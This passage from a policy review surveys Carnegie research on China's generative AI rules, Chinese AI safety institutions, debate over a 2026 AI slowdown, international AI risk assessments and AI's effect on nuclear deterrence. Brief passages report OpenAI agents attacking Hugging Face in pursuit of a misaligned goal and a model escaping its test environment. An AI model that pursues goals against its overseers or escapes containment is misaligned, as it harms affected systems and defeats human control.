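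| Development and security | More restrictive overall | Equal emphasis on both |
| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other bodies |

Sheehan describes the draft's requirements, as does a summary of the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final wording is in an English translation of the government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

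The most important change was to require providers to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. Every language model sometimes produces false statements, so any chatbot would have violated the April wording almost immediately. Under the July wording, a provider can comply by showing what it did to reduce errors. The final text also exempts companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

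The final text kept other demands. It still forbids infringing intellectual property rights, although Sheehan had pointed out how hard it would be to keep infringing material out of training data scraped from millions of websites. Providers must still uphold "Core Socialist Values", and banned content includes anything that incites subversion or harms the nation's image.

Scholars and companies both pressed for the changes. Singer and Sheehan write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Chinese academics held roundtables and published articles proposing softer wording for particular clauses. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its own chatbot a month before the draft, and other large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. They had to work fast because the comment period closed on 10 May (Sun and Zeng, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*).

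Officials had their own reasons to listen. Economic growth had dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and new American export controls threatened their supply of advanced chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final rules second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan see this as a sign of the commission's growing power, because the order of signatures reflects rank in China's bureaucracy.

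The rules became stricter again in practice. The CAC began accepting registry filings only once it was satisfied that a model was safe enough, which made the registry work much like a licensing system. In October 2023 a standards body proposed specific tests. Less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. These demands are heavy, but a company can measure whether it meets them. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

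### Censorship, growth or orders from the top

Observers who see censorship as the main purpose of China's AI rules have a strong case, and Sheehan accepts much of it. He ranks control of information as the overriding goal of all three regulations, ahead of protecting people from AI's social effects and helping Chinese companies to lead. The changes made in 2023 suggest that this goal may matter even more than his funnel implies, since scholars and companies won concessions on accuracy and paperwork while the political duties stayed in place.

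A second rival explanation is industrial policy, and Carnegie's own account has shifted on this point. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. It regulated lightly from 2017, cracked down from 2020 and eased off after ChatGPT. On this view, economic weakness made some softening likely in 2023, and the scholars and Baidu mainly influenced which clauses changed. The two accounts are compatible, but regulators might have relented anyway, so it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered.

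The cycle is also hard to test. It has repeated only a few times, and its two causes have conflicted since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. The party is confident about technology, which favors tighter rules, but worried about the economy, which favors looser ones, so either outcome would fit the cycle.

Sheehan argues that Xi did not direct the AI rules from above. He says state media have not credited Xi with directing them, though they often do so in other fields, and that the rules lack the uncompromising style of policies he did direct, such as the Covid lockdowns. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan counts that as a success for the CAC, which had promoted both issues, but an order from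 above would have produced the same document.

The sources are inconclusive because most of the drafting happens in private. Advisers may exaggerate their own influence, and those who will talk to an American researcher may be unusually open to foreign ideas. Starting from finished regulations creates another bias, because proposals that officials rejected early leave little trace. The method is therefore better at showing how outsiders succeed than how often they fail.

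Sheehan also meant the funnel to help predict policy, and its record so far is mixed. In 2023 he expected a comprehensive national AI law in the years ahead, but the government delayed it and kept adding narrower rules. He correctly suspected that the CAC would lose some of its dominance. He thought the science ministry might gain influence, but the planning agency gained it instead.

### Chinese views of AI safety

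The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official promise of AI *anquan* may refer to censorship, hacking or a system that escapes human control. Until about 2023, the term mostly meant content control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

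At a meeting in July 2024, the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, while a provincial official writing in the *People's Daily* wanted research on "frontier safety technology". Some scientists were much blunter. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, told a Shanghai conference that month that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing.

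Yao and a few other well-connected experts wanted a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstruct what happened from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming it. The role went to a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

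CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Because it is a coalition, the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. It represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't seem to test models itself, although some of its members do.

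CnAISDA's leaders say that the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but cannot determine exactly how the association and the government are related. They suspect that officials care more about taking part in international talks than about catastrophic risks, which would explain why the association has a prominent role abroad and few duties at home. Their interviews reveal more about the experts who built CnAISDA than about the officials who allowed them to do so.

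Sixteen Chinese companies also announced safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's release. The commitments were similar to those that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Rules and proposals since 2025

In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules, which took effect in September, extend the watermarking requirements of the deep synthesis regulation. They fit Sheehan's description of Chinese rule-making as iterative, with regulators issuing a rule quickly and replacing it when they find gaps.

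Other measures were less familiar. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand over their passports, and officials told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials were treating AI as a strategic asset, and outside scholars and journalists probably have less say on such subjects than they had on delivery apps. Sheehan notes that public debate narrows as a subject becomes more politically sensitive.

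Policy has continued in this direction in 2026, though some of it is still only reports and speeches. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. That month Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must take AI's risks very seriously, but he also praised openness. Limits on foreign access would be hard to reconcile with the open models that have made Chinese companies popular abroad.

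Chinese officials are also paying attention to AI's social effects again. Singer and Sheehan have written about Chinese concern over AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Sheehan's newsletter article *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise over two years in fears that AI will displace workers. The party now worries about both unemployment and how worried the public is. The delivery workers' clause began in a similar way, when public anger pushed officials to act.

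### How China reacted to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI, tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Two days later, with Xi and President Trump due to meet in Washington later that month, China's Foreign Ministry called his warning "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial covered in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

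Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that most of the official Chinese criticism was about how Amodei described China, and that little of it dealt with the idea of slowing down. Some observers had nevertheless concluded that China rejected any cooperation on AI safety. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) covers the practical side of a slowdown.

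Events earlier in the year support them. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies all said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond until a proposal came with a plan to hold China back. But Amodei's essay was also more detailed and drew more attention than the earlier statements, which could partly explain the different response.

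Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism more often than rejection. Much of the coverage in China's technology and business press factually reported American executives' positions. Many skeptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in China the same month. Liu expects AI to match his own programming within a year. He describes the race to build it as cruel and says he has no choice but to join. He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone. One post can't represent a whole industry, but it shows that a Chinese engineer can dread the race and still oppose an American plan to manage it.

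Sheehan and Zhuang report that in conversation some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response. This is the most encouraging evidence for supporters of a slowdown, but also the hardest to check, because Sheehan and Zhuang do not name these people. If the policy funnel is accurate, experts like these could eventually shape official policy, as they did with the generative AI rules. In 2023, however, they were asking the government to help Chinese companies catch up, while a slowdown would mean holding those companies back.

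## International AI institutions and the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a world authority for superintelligent AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure that no material goes into weapons. The UN secretary-general soon endorsed the idea. Less than a year later, Carnegie researchers Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick concluded in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no single agency could do the job. They expect a "regime complex" instead, a collection of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works like this, with treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and a network of city governments all handling parts of the problem.

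### Why many institutions and not one

Klein and Patrick give three reasons why a regime complex suits AI. Governments need to make progress on several fronts at once, and an organization that explains the science well may be poorly suited to controlling weapons. Membership can vary with the subject, so every country can discuss principles while a few allies agree on export controls. And work can start with voluntary codes, without waiting years for a treaty.

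They divide the work into four functions and look for models in other fields:

| Function | Possible models | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific understanding | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Its assessments take six to seven years |
| Setting standards and harmonizing national rules | UN agencies for aviation and shipping | AI affects every sector, and private companies lead its development |
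| Sharing access and benefits | Vaccine funds; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | If Western countries attach strict conditions, recipients can turn to China |
| Promoting collective security | IAEA; export control groups; Cold War hotlines | Most AI spreads far more easily than nuclear material |

Klein and Patrick see some promise in clubs of like-minded countries. The G7, for example, set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Although it is informal, banks pull back from countries on its blacklist, and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A similar club could rate countries on AI safety. Klein and Patrick concede that China could form a rival club and that, with nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone.

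Klein and Patrick's main forecast, a regime complex, is hard to get wrong because almost any outcome short of a world agency would count as one. The order in which they expected the four functions to develop is a better test. They thought a scientific body would come first, because its work is relatively technical, and that collective security would be the hardest. So far they have been right about both.

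### Scientific assessments of AI's risks

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considered how two international efforts to assess AI should fit together. Britain had commissioned the first, a report on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the UN was planning the second, a panel. The paper grew out of a workshop that Carnegie held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and its 24 authors include Jon Bateman and Scott Singer of the Technology Program.

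It starts from the premise that a good assessment has to meet conflicting demands. Governments accept findings more readily if they helped to write them, but their involvement slows the work and makes it more political. A broad report appeals to countries that care more about AI's benefits than its dangers, but it gives everyone more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed research improves rigor but leaves out much of what companies know about their newest models.

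The authors therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one every few years on AI's risks and benefits, following the model of the IPCC, whose member governments approve the summary line by line. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, on advanced AI alone. The scientists' report would need a permanent host, but each candidate had a weakness. The national AI safety institutes represented few countries, the OECD's members were mostly rich countries, and the International Science Council had less dependable funding.

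The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and report annually on civilian AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), governments appoint the members and hear updates from them but do not approve the findings. The panel resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues had examined and thought less suitable for AI.

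Bengio's report has stayed closer to their plan. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Inside Privacy notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

| | Scope | Who controls the text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
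| UN report as proposed in 2024 | Risks and benefits of AI in general | Scientists and governments together | Every few years |
| UN panel in 2026 | Seven areas, from science to child safety; no military AI | The 40 experts | Yearly, with extra briefs |
| Independent report as proposed in 2024 | Risks of advanced AI | Independent academics | At least yearly |
| International AI Safety Report in 2026 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Independent experts | Second edition in February 2026 |

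The UN's scientist-led process has not diluted the discussion of AI's dangers, although Pouget and colleagues had feared it would. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In September, when an IPCC-style process would probably still have been discussing its outline, the panel published a brief on the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face that summer. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

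Political support is the weaker point. The Inquirer reported that a US official objected to how the UN had picked the panel and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The United States also declined to back the second edition of Bengio's report after backing the first. If governments had co-written the UN report, they might have felt a stake in it, as the Carnegie and Oxford authors hoped, but a hostile government could also have blocked it. For now, the UN's decision not to have governments co-write the report looks like the better one.

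The two efforts share a leader, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues wanted some overlap of this kind so that each report could draw on the other. However, it makes both efforts vulnerable if governments lose confidence in Bengio. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027.

### What a slowdown would require

Three days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Leicht and Singer set out what companies and governments would have to do before a slowdown could happen.

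Leicht's first condition is that the industry agree on what a slower pace means. A limit could apply to what models can do, to the computing power companies use for research, or to how they split resources between selling current models and building new ones. Each version would hurt some companies more than others. Next, someone has to check compliance. Amodei suggested independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to models, logs and internal messages. Governments or rival companies could also check.

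Finally, the US government would need to remove legal barriers, since antitrust law may forbid competitors to coordinate. It would also have to turn the agreement into law and persuade other countries to join. Leicht saw little prospect of this, because President Trump had shown no interest and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. He thought that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

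Singer is most concerned with verification. Companies and countries that distrust one another need technical ways to prove they are keeping their promises, and researchers do not yet know which will work. He attributes Beijing's hostile first response to its rivalry with Washington, and thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

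Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Jeffrey Prescott, who writes for Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, accuses both leaders and the industry of choosing ceremony over action in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026). He points out that AI executives attended a state dinner for Xi in the same week that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one had escaped its test environment. Two days before the dinner, Trump had told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

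The White House had announced an AI dialogue and a hotline before the summit, but the meeting produced no further details. Prescott says the hotline may amount to an understanding that the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier will answer each other's calls. He fairly criticizes the summit as a missed opportunity, but he may overestimate what it could have achieved. Trump said after the talks that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". If that was true, a better-prepared American president might have achieved little more. Even so, the hotline is the kind of modest, informal measure that Klein and Patrick expected rivals to try first.

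### Second-strike capability

Governments would find a slowdown easier to accept if they could safely fall behind in AI. For a nuclear-armed state, that depends partly on whether its weapons would still deter a rival with much better AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Technology Program and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this question in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" They explained their reasoning at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group.

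Second-strike capability is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. If two rivals both have it, attacking first is suicidal. The capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so countries hide, harden or move them. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone.

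These surviving weapons limit what a stronger country can demand. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington cannot press Moscow too hard on Russian territory or the survival of Russia's government without risking nuclear escalation. If AI removed that protection, the country with the best AI might be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

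### Three ways AI might undermine it

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". The weapons carried by submarines are the hardest to find. Submarines can stay underwater for months, the ocean covers many millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels farther, but modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and satellite searches for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could add data.

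Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Covering the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A temporary advantage is still possible, since the United States tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the Cold War, helped by the submarines' noise and the narrow passages they had to use.

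Missile trucks are easier to see but hard to keep in view. Lalwani explains that crews hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and seldom leave them in one place for long. AI can search satellite images much faster than human analysts, but it still needs a recent image, and a truck may have moved by the time an attacking missile arrives. Dummy trucks and attacks on the satellites would make the search harder.

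To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker has to find all of the defender's nuclear weapons. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 110 is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33 percent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of the attacker's cities. The attacker's odds would be much better if the chances were not independent, for example if a breakthrough exposed every submarine in the same way or the defender's equipment had a common flaw.

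The second approach is to leave the weapons intact and disable command and control, the networks that inform leaders' decisions and carry their orders to the forces. A cyberattack is the obvious method because AI is good at finding flaws in software. But nuclear powers keep several separate channels, some isolated from the internet, and an attacker cannot rehearse against the real system without revealing the plan. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the same flaws.

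Nuclear-armed states can also plan for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make an attack on communications less attractive, but they increase the risk that someone launches by mistake.

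The third approach is better missile defense. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and for most of that time its warheads coast through space, where a light decoy balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead. AI might help the defender tell them apart, but the defender still needs enough interceptors in the right places, and each must hit a target moving at several kilometers per second. A rival can respond with more warheads, more decoys, or weapons that fly low or change course, and these are often cheaper than the defenses against them.

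### Whether deterrence would survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, mainly because a leader would need extraordinary confidence to strike first. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this claim, which only a war could conclusively test. Meanwhile, the rival would be working on countermeasures.

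People who expect AI to give one country decisive power dispute that last point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. On this view, AI that improves itself would compress decades of military research into a few years, leaving a rival no time to respond. The AI might also invent detection methods that nobody has thought of.

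The disagreement is mostly about speed, and Lalwani accepts that a sudden leap could change the calculation. Leicht has said that some researchers already see the beginnings of AI that speeds up its own development. But even if research moves fast, factories would still have to build a fleet of underwater drones or thousands of interceptors, crews would have to deploy them, and rivals would probably notice. Aschenbrenner's scenario therefore needs a leap in manufacturing as well as in intelligence, which makes it less likely in the short term but does not rule it out.

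Deterrence could also fail because a government believes an adversary's AI has undermined it, even if that AI does not work. A state that fears it could not retaliate after a nuclear attack may build more weapons, prepare to launch at the first warning, or let lower-ranking officers fire without orders from the capital. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a country feels compelled to use its weapons before an AI-assisted attacker can find them.

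Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, makes the related argument that states confident in their second strike have less reason to hand dangerous nuclear tasks to machines, while insecure ones may automate to ensure they can retaliate. If he is right, the United States has an interest in China and Russia feeling secure, and improvements in American surveillance could make their arsenals more dangerous. Security may not be enough to keep AI out of nuclear systems, though. The American deterrent is among the safest from attack, yet according to the Federation's report, AI is already part of some of the systems around nuclear command.

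### Ankit Panda and Tong Zhao

Carnegie's other main writers on this subject, Ankit Panda and Tong Zhao, work in its Nuclear Policy Program rather than its Technology Program, though Corey Hinderstein oversees both. The Federation of American Scientists published Panda's paper with the findings of a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. He asks what people who work on AI can learn from the nuclear age, and much of his answer warns against drawing too many lessons from it.

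His main example is the comparison between computing power and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Inspectors know roughly how much fissile material a weapon requires and can account for every kilogram in a country. Nobody can give an equivalent figure for dangerous AI, because data, training methods and design also matter. Private companies also own most of the computing power, whereas states have always controlled the material in weapons programs. This adds a technical reason for Klein and Patrick's doubts about an IAEA for AI.

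Panda also questions whether the world would recognize a decisive breakthrough. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to everyone, but when American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about what they had found, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviets had the bomb. The uncertainty could be worse with AI. One country might gain a real advantage without its rivals noticing, or its rivals might panic over an advantage that did not exist.

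Panda does think some lessons from nuclear weapons apply to AI. The United States vets everyone who handles nuclear weapons, and he would extend this to people who run AI systems in sensitive military posts, partly because chatbots have reportedly changed their users' behavior. He adds that misperception and poor communication caused the most dangerous nuclear crises, so well-behaved AI would not be enough unless the organizations using it were also careful.

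Zhao writes more often about China's nuclear forces than about AI. He has described Chinese fears that the United States could destroy most of China's missiles with precision weapons and intercept the rest. AI-assisted surveillance would worsen those fears. He has also argued that political motives drive much of China's nuclear buildup, including a belief that a larger arsenal will make Washington treat China with more respect. Proving that AI cannot find Chinese submarines might therefore do little to slow the buildup.

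In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the launch order but not the AI that tracks submarines, analyzes warnings and advises commanders. A leader who relied on a mistaken AI analysis could therefore start a nuclear war even with the decision under human control.
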